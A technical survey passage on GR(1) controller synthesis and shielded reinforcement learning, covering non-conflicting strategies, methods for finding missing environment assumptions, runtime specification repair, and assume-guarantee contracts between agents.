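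*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) rules out strategies that win by preventing the environment from meeting its assumptions. It requires a strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that after every finite run the strategy allows, the environment can still continue in some way that satisfies all its recurrence assumptions. This property depends on which other continuations were possible, so it can't be checked on a single run or expressed as another GR(1) condition. Enforcing it requires changing the synthesis algorithm.

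The new algorithm has a fourth fixed point, which tightens the condition for waiting:

νZ. μY. νX. μV. (g ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬a ∧ Pre∃(V) ∧ Pre(V ∪ (X ∖ a)))

Pre∃(V) contains the states from which at least one combination of moves leads into V. The set V starts empty and grows outwards from the goal. A waiting state now counts as winning only if the goal can still be reached from it with the environment's help. When the robot is in the hall and the door is closed, the environment can open the door and the robot can enter the room, so this state still counts as winning. No sequence of moves leads from the wedged state to the room, so that state no longer counts as winning.

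The strategy from this computation is certain to be non-conflicting if every run that achieves the system's goals also satisfies the environment's assumptions. The robot example meets this condition because the robot can reach the room only through an open door. Otherwise, the designer first adds the missing assumptions to the system's goals. The bound on the number of symbolic steps is still proportional to m·n·N².

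In the experiments, a robot and a moving obstacle shared a maze with a narrow passage, and each had to visit certain cells infinitely often. The table compares the standard algorithm with the new one.

| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard: states in strategy | Standard: time | New: states in strategy | New: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | under 1 s | 46 | under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
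| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

Every strategy from the standard algorithm in this table prevented the obstacle from reaching its cells, so their small size and short computation times are no advantage. When Majumdar and colleagues let the obstacle jump over the robot, blocking became impossible. The standard strategy for the 3 × 20 maze then had 3,926 states and took 37 seconds to compute, compared with 6,000 states and 163 seconds for the new algorithm.

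*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, by Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, also shows how to compute controllers that never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, and adds faster ways to detect specifications that are not well-separated.

For a learning agent, a shield built from the smaller winning region solves only part of the problem. It forbids the wedge because the damage is permanent. But if the robot could instead hold the door shut by leaning against it, the shield would let it lean there forever. The robot could step aside at any time, so this state would remain in the region. Unlike a non-conflicting strategy, a shield that only keeps the agent in the region does not make it eventually step aside.

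### When the environment is another shielded agent

A system usually has little influence on wind or the inflow of a tank, but agents that share a space can affect each other's assumptions with almost every move. In the maze experiments, the "obstacle" is a second robot, which is assumed to reach its own two cells infinitely often. This assumption is also the second robot's task. On the smallest maze, the standard algorithm makes the first robot wait until the second has moved up, then occupy the second robot's lower cell and stay there, which prevents the second robot from fulfilling its task.

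If the second robot's specification is the mirror image, its assumption is that the first robot keeps reaching its cells. The first robot has stopped, so this assumption is false too. Both robots then satisfy their specifications without doing their jobs. They may never collide or break a step rule, so a monitor that checks only for safety violations would detect nothing wrong. The two computers that each wait for the other's first packet fail in the same way.

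Learning makes such failures more likely to show up and persist. The standard GR(1) shield allows the blocking moves, and an agent can learn to use them if its reward favours short trips or a good parking position. The other agent then has fewer chances to earn its own reward, whatever it learns.

Non-conflicting strategies help, but they rely on a very flexible environment. Majumdar and colleagues describe a second robot that has to recharge in the lower left of the maze before it can go to the upper right. The first robot's strategy leaves the way up open but blocks the way back, so the second robot cannot recharge and then take the route that the algorithm treats as available. Another agent's shield can cause the same problem. If its mask forbids the only move that the first agent has left open, that agent cannot satisfy the assumption in practice, even though it can in the model. The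 designer therefore has to include each agent's mask in the model of the others.

*Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* studies agents whose goals require fairness assumptions about each other. It proves that in some games no set of ordinary GR(1) recurrence conditions on states is enough to express these assumptions, even though the agents could achieve all their goals by cooperating. This happens because the agents' liveness goals depend on one another in a circle. The paper therefore makes the assumptions conditional and arranges them in nested games, so that an agent must help only in situations where it does not depend on the help it gives.

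## How are missing assumptions found when no shield exists?

If a specification is unrealizable, the starting state lies outside the winning region, so no shield exists for it. The designer can then drop a requirement or add an assumption that rules out the environment's counterstrategy, which synthesis tools can compute. All of this happens before any agent acts.

### A request that never gets its grant

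Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann ran into this problem while specifying hardware. In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, they reduce it to three signals. In each step, the system first sets grant, and the environment then sets req and cancel. There are two rules:

- G(req → XF grant): after every request, a grant follows at some later step.
- G((cancel ∨ grant) → X ¬grant): no grant directly follows a cancel or another grant.

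The environment wins by sending one request and cancelling forever.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| req | on | off | off | off |
| cancel | on | on | on | on |
| grant | either | must be off | must be off | must be off |

The environment can start doing this at any time, so the winning region is empty. To exclude the counterstrategy, the designer can look for something that is true of all its runs and assume the opposite. For example, cancel eventually stays on forever, it is on in two consecutive steps, and it is on at least once. Negating these facts gives three candidates:

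| Candidate | Formula | A harmless environment that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely often no cancel | GF ¬cancel | Cancels forever but never sends a request |
| No two cancels in a row | G(cancel → X ¬cancel) | Cancels twice in a row, then never again |
| Never a cancel | G ¬cancel | Cancels once |

All three candidates make the specification realizable. Under GF ¬cancel, the system keeps grant off until a step without a cancel and then grants in the next step. The other two candidates imply GF ¬cancel, so the same strategy works under them, but they exclude many more environments.

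A needlessly strong assumption can also make a shield unsafe, because a violated assumption releases the system from its guarantees, as Bloem and colleagues note. A single cancel violates G ¬cancel, so a shield computed under that assumption may allow a grant directly after the cancel, which the specification forbids. A shield computed under the weaker assumption GF ¬cancel still blocks the grant, because a single cancel does not violate that assumption.

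Even GF ¬cancel is stricter than necessary, since cancels do no harm when there are no requests. An obvious repair is G(req → F ¬cancel), but it fails. Suppose the environment sends a request without a cancel in step 0:

- If the system grants in step 1, the environment sends another request without a cancel in that step and then cancels forever. The system may not grant twice in a row, so it can't grant in step 2, and the cancels block all later grants. The request from step 1 stays open.
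- If the system does not grant in step 1, the environment cancels from that step on, and the request from step 0 stays open.

Each request came in a step without a cancel, so the assumption holds in both cases. The formula G(req → XF ¬cancel) works because it requires a step without a cancel after the request. The weaker formula G(req → XF(¬cancel ∨ grant)) also works, and it no longer restricts the environment once the system has granted the request.

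### Why "as weak as possible" is hard to define

There may be no single weakest assumption. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann give the example `(out U in₁) ∨ (¬out U in₂)`, where the system controls only `out`. The system can succeed by keeping `out` on if `in₁` is sure to come on eventually, or by keeping it off if `in₂` is. Assuming only that one of the two inputs will come on is not enough, because that doesn't determine which value of `out` the system should choose.

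A weaker assumption can also restrict the agent. Suppose `out` must be on one step after `in`, and `out` must never be on twice in a row. The natural assumption is that `in` is never on twice in a row. A weaker assumption also allows every run in which `out` comes on at some point without `in` having been on one step before. Once the agent turns `out` on this way, the weaker assumption holds even if the environment later sends `in` twice in a row, which the agent cannot respond to correctly. A shield would therefore have to forbid this harmless action.

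Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann avoid this by working on the game graph and restricting only the environment's moves. Their algorithm has two stages:

1. Find the cooperative region, which contains the states from which the system and the environment could still meet the specification together. Forbid every environment move that leaves this region.
2. Choose some of the remaining environment moves and require them to be fair. If the play visits the starting state of a fair move infinitely often, the environment must make that move infinitely often.

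The forbidden moves are the unique smallest set that is sufficient for the safety part without excluding any useful cooperation, and the algorithm finds them in polynomial time. Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, even when the only goal is to visit certain states infinitely often, so the algorithm computes a locally minimal set instead. It starts by treating all environment moves as fair, then drops them one at a time as long as the system can still win.

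To test a set of fair moves, the algorithm replaces the environment's choice with a partly random one and checks whether the system wins with probability 1. This works because, when a random choice recurs forever, each option occurs infinitely often with probability 1. For a goal of the form GF g or FG g, one test takes quadratic time.

For the request example, this method finds an assumption weaker than GF ¬cancel. The assumption is an automaton that Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann could not express as a temporal formula. A designer judging whether the real environment meets the assumption may find the automaton hard to read.

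### Formulas from a counterstrategy

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, generate short formulas instead. Their algorithm automates the search that produced the three candidates above:

1. Compute a counterstrategy and treat it as a graph.
2. Find patterns that hold on every path through the graph. A pattern says that the path eventually stays in a set of states, eventually visits a set, or eventually moves from one set directly into another.
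3. Replace each state with the values that the environment's signals have there, using only the signals that the designer has selected.
4. Negate the resulting formulas, and discard any that contradict the existing assumptions.
5. Add one candidate to the specification. If the specification is still unrealizable, compute a new counterstrategy and repeat, up to a chosen number of rounds.

The algorithm finds the weakest candidates for each pattern type and selection of signals, so the results depend on which signals the designer selects. In the request example, selecting only cancel produces candidates that include GF ¬cancel, while the corresponding candidate for both inputs is the weaker GF(req ∨ ¬cancel). This weaker assumption is insufficient because the environment can still request and cancel in every step, so the algorithm needs another round.

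The algorithm has no information about what the designer intended. Alur and colleagues tested a version of the request example with an extra output signal and published three of the resulting assumptions. One forbids the environment from ever cancelling, and another forbids it from cancelling from the second step on.

An earlier method by Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011) mines assumptions from templates, which are formulas with blanks for signals. As Alur and colleagues describe it, the designer writes the templates, and the program fills the blanks in every possible way. The program looks for a formula that the counterstrategy satisfies and adds the formula's negation as an assumption. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of selected signals, and the counterstrategy may fail to satisfy most of them.

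A lift that serves three floors illustrates the difference. The lift may move up only if someone has pressed a button, but it must visit every floor infinitely often. The counterstrategy is never to press a button. Alur and colleagues' method generated three candidate assumptions and discarded one as inconsistent. Of the remaining two, the first assumes that someone presses a button infinitely often, and the second assumes that someone presses a button after every step without a pressed button. To find the first, the template method would need a template with three blanks and have to try eight candidates, only one of which fits the counterstrategy.

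Alur and colleagues also took a working specification of a hardware bus and removed the assumption that the bus is ready infinitely often. Their method recovered it from a single five-state counterstrategy, after generating five candidates. However, they had restricted recurrence assumptions to the "ready" signal, which made the test much easier. Another assumption the method found works only because one device never requests the bus after the first step.

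*Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) describes a different kind of assumption, a limit on the number of states the environment may have. Such a limit can make a specification realizable, but using it takes a lot of computation. It would not help with the request example, because an environment with a single state can request and cancel forever.

### Letting a proof choose the signals

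*Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (Cavezza and Alrajeh, 2016) removes the need to select signals. The method takes one run of the counterstrategy and a minimal set of guarantees that the system cannot meet together. It translates the run and the relevant assumptions into a Boolean formula α, and the guarantees into a formula β. The run violates the guarantees, so α and β contradict each other.

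A solver then computes a Craig interpolant, a formula that follows from α, contradicts β and mentions only variables that occur in both. The interpolant gives a reason why this run defeats the system. In the lift example, the reason is that nobody presses any of the three buttons in the first steps. Translating the interpolant back into temporal logic and negating it gives the candidate assumptions.

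These candidates are weaker than those of Alur and colleagues for the same signals. Suppose the counterstrategy can go from state q to either q₁ or q₂. Alur and colleagues' patterns must hold on every path, so the corresponding assumption forbids both moves. Cavezza and Alrajeh forbid only the move in their chosen run. Forbidding that one move is enough to exclude the counterstrategy, because one of its runs then violates the assumptions.

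They tested the method on the lift and on bus specifications of different sizes, again without the assumption that the bus is ready infinitely often.

| Specification | Inputs and outputs | Longest run used, in states | Most rounds needed | Sufficient sets of assumptions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Bus with 2 masters | 23 | 4 | 3 | 17 |
| Bus with 4 masters | 34 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
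| Bus with 8 masters | 55 | 18 | 7 | 80 |

The number of rounds was small, although in the worst case it can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. The resulting assumptions were of mixed quality. One of the three for the lift contradicts an existing assumption, so the specification becomes realizable only because no environment can satisfy both. For the bus with two masters, one resulting assumption requires the bus to be ready at least every second step, which is stricter than the assumption that had been removed.

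Most of the other bus results require the current owner of the bus to change infinitely often. The arbiter sets this signal, so it might be able to make the assumption false by never changing the owner. The method also fails when the solver returns an interpolant whose parts cannot be separated by step and by input and output, because such an interpolant cannot be translated into GR(1).

### Assumptions that exclude no successful run

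Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, stop looking for the smallest assumption. They call an assumption Ψ for a goal Φ adequately permissive if it meets three conditions:

- Sufficient: under Ψ, the system can win from every state in the cooperative region.
- Implementable: the environment can satisfy Ψ from every state, whatever the system does.
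- Permissive: every run that satisfies Φ also satisfies Ψ.

In the request example, the assumption GF ¬cancel is not permissive, because it excludes the successful run with no requests and constant cancels. The assumption G(req → XF(¬cancel ∨ grant)) is permissive, because any run that grants every request satisfies it. The environment can always satisfy this second assumption by not cancelling, and it is sufficient when play starts without an open request.

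Requiring assumptions to be implementable also stops a robot from falsifying one by wedging a door shut. Once the door is wedged, the environment can't satisfy "the door is open infinitely often", so this assumption is not implementable. A suitable replacement is "if the robot is infinitely often in front of a closed but unwedged door, the environment opens it infinitely often". Wedging the door doesn't falsify this assumption, but it makes the robot miss its goal, so a shield computed under the assumption forbids the wedge. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) has a similar category of "ensurable" assumptions, which no controller strategy can falsify.

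The replacement is a live group, one of the conditions in strategy templates. To find live groups, the algorithm works outwards from the goal. It first adds all states from which the system can reach the covered area without help, and then the environment states that have a move into this area, which are the only states where it requires help. For a graph with n states, this takes time proportional to at most n⁴, while finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard.

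Anand and colleagues compared their tool, SImPA, with their own reimplementation of GIST, an older tool that uses only forbidden moves and single fair moves. They tested both on 230 games from a synthesis competition, with a time limit of one hour.

| Result | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time | 64.8 s | 1,079.0 s |
| Ran out of time | 0 | 59 |
| Found no sufficient assumption | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster on every game. When GIST failed to find an assumption, it was because its language cannot express that the environment may make a move only finitely often.

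The methods differ mainly in what they optimize.

| Method | How weak is the assumption? | Can the environment always fulfil it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden and fair moves | Smallest safety part, locally minimal fair part | Yes, from the starting state | Polynomial for the safety part, NP-hard for the fewest fair moves |
| Templates | Depends on the templates | Depends on the templates | Exponentially many candidates |
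| Counterstrategy patterns | Weakest of its form for the selected signals | Not guaranteed; the program checks only that some run satisfies all assumptions | Repeated synthesis, up to a chosen number of rounds |
| Interpolation | Weaker than patterns for the same signals | Not guaranteed; it may restrict the system's outputs | Repeated synthesis, doubly exponentially many rounds at worst |
| Adequately permissive | Excludes no successful run | Yes, from every state | At most proportional to n⁴ |

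As with GR(1) synthesis, the polynomial bounds are in the number of states, not variables. Methods based on patterns or interpolation must solve a game in every round, but they produce formulas that a designer can compare with the real environment.

### When the environment is another component

If another agent sends the cancels, GF ¬cancel becomes a guarantee that the other agent must provide. The designer adds it to that agent's specification and checks whether the agent can still meet its own goals. An assumption that is too strong can make the other agent's task impossible. For example, an agent that has to cancel whenever a person walks by cannot guarantee G ¬cancel.

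In an example from Anand and colleagues, player 0 needs the play to eventually stay within the vertices v₁ and v₂, and player 1 needs it to eventually stay in v₁. GIST's method gives player 0 the assumption that player 1 keeps leaving v₁ if the play visits it infinitely often. This assumption is sufficient and implementable, but player 1 can't satisfy it and also achieve its own goal. A permissive assumption, under which player 1 takes a certain other edge only finitely often, leaves both goals achievable.

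For shields, however, the weakest assumption may not be the most practical, because an ordinary mask cannot enforce a liveness property such as GF ¬cancel. The other agent's shield can enforce "no two cancels in a row" by blocking cancel immediately after each cancel. If the other agent can do its job under this rule, this stricter assumption is easier to rely on.

Alur, Moarref and Topcu later used their patterns to refine the contracts of connected components. According to Filippidis and Murray's *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information*, that method cannot handle components connected in a circle. Filippidis and Murray's method can, if the agents take turns and see all variables.

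Their algorithm first restricts all agents to the cooperative region. Then it builds assumptions for each recurrence goal. Suppose a robot wants to reach a room infinitely often, and a second agent operates the door:

1. Find the set A of states from which the robot can force its way to the goal. This includes the hall with an open door.
2. Find the states from which the door operator can force the play into A. This includes the hall with a closed door.
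3. Among these, keep the set r of states where the robot can wait until the operator acts.
4. Assume that the play does not stay in r forever. The operator can guarantee this without relying on the robot.
5. Treat A and r together as the new goal, and repeat until r is empty.

Step 3 is necessary because the robot may be unable to wait. If it had to leave to recharge after every failed attempt, the operator could close the door each time it came back. The play would keep leaving r, so the assumption would hold, but the robot would never reach the room. If some states remain uncovered when r is empty, the algorithm swaps the agents' roles and creates a nested game. In that game, the operator must bring the play into the area already covered, and it may make assumptions about the robot.

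Full information matters because when both agents see everything in a turn-based game, one of them can always force the next step of progress. If the robot can't do so from any uncovered state, the operator can from at least one, so the algorithm can determine which agent to make responsible. When an agent has hidden variables, the other may not know which moves it can make. The agents must also tell each other which goal they are pursuing, or they may keep undoing each other's progress.

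The computation takes time polynomial in the number of states and linear in the number of recurrence goals. It stores the assumptions as decision diagrams, which are hard for people to read. This matters less here than for assumptions about wind or inflow, because synthesis shows whether the other agent can guarantee the assumptions, so the designer doesn't have to judge whether they are realistic.

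## Do the assumptions still hold when the other parties are learning?

Synthesis can show that another agent is able to fulfil an assumption, but whether the agent does so while its policy changes depends on the kind of assumption. For example, if agent 1 assumes that agent 2 never cancels twice in a row, agent 2's shield can enforce this whatever agent 2 learns.

A GR(1) shield does not enforce the fairness assumption GF ¬cancel. It keeps agent 2 in states from which the agent can still stop cancelling, but agent 2's policy determines whether it ever does.

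### Fairness when exploration fades

An agent that keeps exploring at random will eventually take every action its shield allows. But agents usually explore less as training goes on, and whether they keep taking an action then depends on how fast they reduce exploration.

Suppose a robot relies on another agent to open a door infinitely often, and that agent opens it only when exploring. Let pₖ be the probability that it opens the door at its k-th opportunity, independently of what happened before. The chance that the door stays closed from opportunity n+1 through opportunity N is the product of the factors 1 − pₖ. For two simple schedules, most of the terms cancel:

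- If pₖ = 1/k, the chance is n/N.
- If pₖ = 1/k², the chance is n(N+1) / ((n+1)N).

If a learning agent opens the door with probability 1/k at its kth opportunity, independently of the others, the chance that it leaves the door closed from opportunity n+1 through N is n/N. This goes to 0 as N grows, so with probability 1 the agent opens the door infinitely often. If the probability is 1/k² instead, the chance approaches n/(n+1). After 10 opportunities, the chance that the door never opens again is 10/11, or about 91%, and after 100 it is about 99%. With probability 1, the agent eventually stops opening the door.

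The Borel–Cantelli lemmas imply that, with probability 1, the agent opens the door infinitely often if the sum p₁ + p₂ + … is infinite, and only finitely often if it is finite. This also holds without independence if pₖ is the probability given everything that has happened so far.

| Probability at the k-th opportunity | Sum | What happens to the door |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | infinite | Opens forever, every 40 opportunities on average |
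| 1/k | infinite | Opens forever, but the waits have no finite average |
| 0.99ᵏ | 99 | Eventually stays closed |
| 1/k² | about 1.64 | Eventually stays closed |

The second row satisfies the fairness assumption, but after 1,000 opportunities there is an even chance that the door will stay closed for at least 1,000 more. The robot's deliveries become increasingly rare even though no party has broken the contract.

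A lower limit on exploration avoids this problem during training. In Georgescu and colleagues' experiments, the agents that used DQN, a deep version of Q-learning, reduced their rate of random actions from 100% to 5% over the first fifth of training and kept it there. But if engineers switch exploration off at deployment, the door opens only if the learned policy opens it. The agent might also learn to stay away from the door, and then it has only finitely many opportunities to open it.

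Rewards can change how a learning agent behaves, but not the probabilities of chance events in nature. In Georgescu and colleagues' simulated mine, methane clears with probability 1/4 in each step and returns with probability 1/6, so gaps of two steps without methane recur forever with probability 1. A designer who wants the same certainty about a learning agent has to create it, for instance with a shield that counts missed chances and eventually forces the action. If the agents train one after another, as in cascading learning, the designer can also check each finished policy before the next agent relies on it.

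### Detecting a broken assumption

A monitor can detect a violation of a safety assumption when it happens, but never a violation of a fairness assumption. Georgescu and colleagues need a fairness assumption in the mine example if the system must eventually clear high water. The pump must stay off after methane, so the specification assumes that gaps of two steps without methane recur infinitely often. Their monitor can issue a warning when no such gap has occurred for a long time, but the warning does not immediately trigger a repair.

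Their method therefore repairs violations of step-by-step assumptions. It uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that finds logical rules consistent with given examples. The repair works as follows:

1. An environment checker translates each state into the true-or-false facts of the specification and compares them with the assumptions. If one fails, the method pauses the agent and passes on the trace, the record of events up to that point.
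2. The learning program ILASP weakens the assumptions until they allow the trace.
3. The synthesis tool Spectra tests whether the system can still meet its guarantees under the weaker assumptions. If it can, the new winning region becomes the new shield.
4. Otherwise, Spectra returns a counterstrategy, and ILASP weakens the guarantees so that this counterstrategy no longer defeats the system. This step may need several rounds.
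5. Spectra computes the shield for the weakened specification, and the agent continues.

In the mine, the method drops the assumption that high water and methane never occur together as soon as they do. The rule to pump after high water then conflicts with the rule not to pump after methane. The repair keeps the methane rule and weakens the pumping rule to

G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)

The logic also allowed the opposite choice, which keeps the pump running in explosive gas. Georgescu and colleagues justify their choice by the danger of an explosion, which is not in the specification. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel use the same example in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* to argue that a repair program should keep both options and let a person decide.

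The soundness theorem for the repair states four properties. Let A and G be the old assumptions and guarantees, and A′ and G′ the new ones:

- The observed trace satisfies A′.
- Some system can meet G′ in every environment that satisfies A′.
- Every run that satisfied A also satisfies A′.
- Every run that satisfied G also satisfies G′.

The last property means that the repair never adds a requirement. It does not limit how much the repair can weaken the guarantees, since dropping all of them would satisfy all four properties. The algorithm tries smaller changes first, but this is not part of the theorem.

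### Results in the mine and under water

In both experiments, Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in an environment that matched the specification, then evaluated them in one that broke an assumption. The mine environment rewards agents for saving energy and for avoiding high water and frequent switching. Results for the learning agents are averages over 10 training runs of 200,000 steps. Rewards closer to zero are better, and an episode succeeds if it satisfies both the methane rule and the weakened pumping rule throughout.

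| Method in the mine | Reward in evaluation | Success in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0.00 |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 1.00 |
| DQN without a shield | −672 | 0.00 |
| DQN with a static shield for both rules | −747 | 0.00 |
| DQN with the adaptive shield | −765 | 1.00 |
| CPO | −780 | 0.01 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 0.01 |

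CPO and PPO-Lagrangian are learning algorithms designed to keep violations below a limit without a shield. Both succeeded in every training episode but failed almost completely when methane and high water coincided. The static shield failed because it allowed the agent's action whenever the two rules conflicted. Two more static shields, each enforcing only one rule, also had a success rate of 0.00.

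The adaptive shield was the only method that combined full success with a reward close to that of the other learning agents. But a designer who had ranked the two rules in advance could have met the same success criterion with a static shield that keeps the pump off when they conflict, so the repair is useful when nobody has foreseen the conflict.

The second environment is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The specification assumes that each step underwater uses one unit of oxygen. In the evaluation, the submarine used two units per step once the level had fallen to 48 of 64. The table shows averages over five training runs of 10 million steps. Success means only that the submarine never ran out of oxygen.

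| Method in Seaquest | Reward in training | Reward in evaluation | Success in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a shield | 142 | 0 | 0.00 |
| PPO with a shield that ignores depth | 377 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| PPO with a static shield | 224 | 0 | 0.00 |
| PPO with a shield repaired in advance | 262 | 76 | 1.00 |
| PPO with the adaptive shield | 225 | 59 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 20 | 20 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 20 | 22 | 1.00 |

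The adaptive shield did about as well as one computed with knowledge of the change. Their rewards were within the margin of error of each other (20 points for the adaptive shield and 14 for the other). CPO and PPO-Lagrangian stayed safe by being so cautious that they earned little reward even in training.

The repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the two goals of continuing to rescue divers at depths 68 and 92. Both dives need more oxygen than the tank holds. The submarine moves 4 units of depth per step, so a dive to 68 and back takes at least 33 steps under water. At two units of oxygen per step, that needs 66 units, and the tank holds 64. A dive to 44 needs only 42 units, and the repair kept that goal.

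Neither experiment measured whether the agents achieved their recurrence goals, which the shield does not enforce.

### What a repair cannot undo

A repair starts only after an assumption has failed, and by then the agent may already be in a state from which no shield can keep it safe. Georgescu and colleagues state as a corollary that the current state always lies in the new winning region, but this does not follow from the four properties. The new specification can be met from its starting states, but the agent reached its current state under the old shield, which may have allowed moves that the new one forbids.

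In Seaquest, the submarine happened to have enough oxygen left to surface. Every dive begins with a full tank, so when the oxygen level reaches 48, the submarine can't be deeper than 68. It can surface from there in 17 steps, which use 34 units. If the faster consumption had begun at 40, the submarine could already have been at the bottom, at depth 92. Surfacing would take 23 steps but the oxygen would last for only 20, so the submarine would be lost even though the checker would report the violation at once.

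Outside a simulation, pausing for the repair is another weakness, because water keeps rising and oxygen keeps falling while the programs run. Georgescu and colleagues note that the exchange between ILASP and Spectra can become a bottleneck when specifications are large or repairs are frequent.

A repair can also remove more of a specification than necessary. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* shows this with an arbiter that grants two devices access to a bus. The arbiter must never grant access while the bus is locked, and the specification assumes that the bus is never locked. After a single lock, the earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. It could have kept every guarantee by weakening the assumption instead, either to the bus being unlocked whenever the arbiter grants access or to every lock eventually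 ending (GF unlocked).

The paper's new method also searches for repairs of this second kind, and in its five case studies it found repairs that preserve all the original guarantees. But once "always unlocked" is weakened to "infinitely often unlocked", a monitor can no longer check the assumption. If another learning agent controls the lock, that agent's shield can no longer enforce the assumption either, so whether it holds depends on the agent's policy.

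Among repairs with the same guarantees, the paper prefers the strongest assumption that fits the observation, while methods that search for missing assumptions before deployment usually look for the weakest. The argument for strong assumptions is that one violation gives little evidence of what else the environment may do. A repair that generalizes far beyond that violation can do so in the wrong direction, and the next violation may then force the system to give up a guarantee that a smaller first repair would have preserved.

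### When other agents rely on the guarantee that changes

Georgescu and colleagues experiment with a single agent and leave multi-agent systems to future work. With several agents, weakening one agent's guarantee changes an assumption of every agent that relies on it.

In Brorholt and colleagues' chemical plant, the shield of unit 4 relies on unit 1 never running empty. Suppose unit 1's external provider delivers less than the model allows, and a repair weakens unit 1's guarantee to "never empty while the provider delivers normally". The repair is sound for unit 1, but unit 4's shield still assumes that an open inlet from unit 1 always delivers, so unit 4 may run empty while obeying its shield. If each unit has its own checker, unit 4's checker detects the problem only when an inlet fails to deliver. A repair then weakens unit 4's guarantee, which creates the same problem for the units it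 supplies.

It would be safer to pass on the change as soon as the repair makes it. Under the ordered rule, only the shields of later agents need recomputing. In a jointly certified contract, every mask may depend on the changed obligation, so the whole contract needs recertifying, with a check that the current joint state lies in the new winning region. Agents that switch contracts only between episodes avoid this check, but a repair may be necessary during an episode.

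The order of the updates matters too. In the 0/1 game, suppose agent 2 has committed to 0 and agent 1 may choose freely. If a repair releases agent 2 from its commitment before agent 1 is notified, both may choose 1. The safe sequence is to restrict agent 1 to 0, wait for its confirmation, and then let agent 2 choose 1. A guarantee can therefore change safely only if the agents that depend on it can restrict their own choices in time.

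### Tolerating brief violations

An older line of research covers how to prepare systems for violated assumptions in advance. Bloem and colleagues (2014) motivate this with a flight control system that works correctly for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals. If 100 or more planes arrive, the assumption is false, and a synthesized system may stop serving planes altogether without violating its specification.

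As Bloem and colleagues describe it, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu compute k-resilient controllers, which keep all their guarantees as long as no more than k violations of safety assumptions occur between two violation-free periods that are long enough for the controller to recover. If tolerating more violations of one assumption means tolerating fewer of another, the method lists all the best compromises for the designer. No repair is necessary at run time because the controller never enters a state from which k violations could cause a failure.

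*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (Ehlers and Raman, 2014) uses the number k to find mistakes in specifications. In one example, a robot must visit a delivery area one cell away from an obstacle, and the specification assumes that the robot always moves as commanded. Only one wrong move should be tolerable, but the analysis reported a k of five. This was because delivery requests could arrive only after the robot signalled that it was ready, and the specification didn't require it to signal. A robot that never signalled could stay far from the obstacle forever. Adding the missing guarantee reduced k to one.

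Other definitions of robustness allow some violations. In *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (2012), a system is robust if finitely many violations by the environment cause only finitely many violations by the system. *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014) adds a separate requirement that the system should still fulfil as many guarantees as possible when a liveness assumption fails.

Whether these definitions help with a learning partner depends on why the partner breaks the assumption. Exploration causes scattered violations, which resemble the glitches that k-resilience was designed to handle. If an unshielded partner breaks a safety assumption in 2.5% of steps, and the controller needs 10 steps without a violation to recover, the chance of another violation during recovery is about 22%. A 1-resilient controller would therefore lose its guarantee after roughly one in five violations.

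The same fading exploration that voids a fairness assumption can make violations of a safety assumption tolerable. If the partner explores at a constant rate, it breaks the safety assumption infinitely often, and the 2012 definition gives no guarantee. If exploration fades like 1/k², the violations eventually stop, and the definition applies. But when the partner's policy itself has changed, the violations are not brief, and only a new contract or a shield on the partner will help.

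### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

All the methods so far treat a guarantee as either holding or failing. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2024) lets agents learn to fulfil contracts and gives a lower bound on the probability that every agent succeeds.

Each contract is a regular language, a set of finite sequences that a finite automaton can recognize. The automaton reads labels, which are coarse descriptions of the agent's state, and the agent has fulfilled its task once the automaton reaches an accepting state. Because the sequences are finite, a contract can require the agent to reach the target within 40 steps but not to reach it infinitely often, which avoids fairness assumptions that nobody can check.

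For two agents, agent 1 knows its own state s₁, the state q₁ of its own automaton and the state q₂ of agent 2's automaton. It doesn't know agent 2's exact state. Agent 1 learns by playing a game against an imaginary opponent that controls agent 2. Each step of the game has three parts:

1. The opponent chooses agent 2's next label from those that agent 2's contract still allows.
2. Agent 1 chooses an action.
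3. The opponent chooses the worst exact state of agent 2 that fits the label.

The agent receives a reward of 1 if both automata reach accepting states. Its expected reward under the best strategy, v₁, is therefore a probability of success against the worst partner that keeps the contract. Agent 2 plays the corresponding game and gets v₂. Kazemi and colleagues prove that

P(φ₁ ∧ φ₂) ≥ v₁ × v₂

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the two tasks. If the values are 0.95 and 0.9, both agents succeed with a probability of at least 0.855. Kazemi and colleagues state that the proof extends to larger networks, but the bound weakens quickly as agents are added. With 0.95 for each agent, it is 0.63 for nine agents and 0.44 for sixteen.

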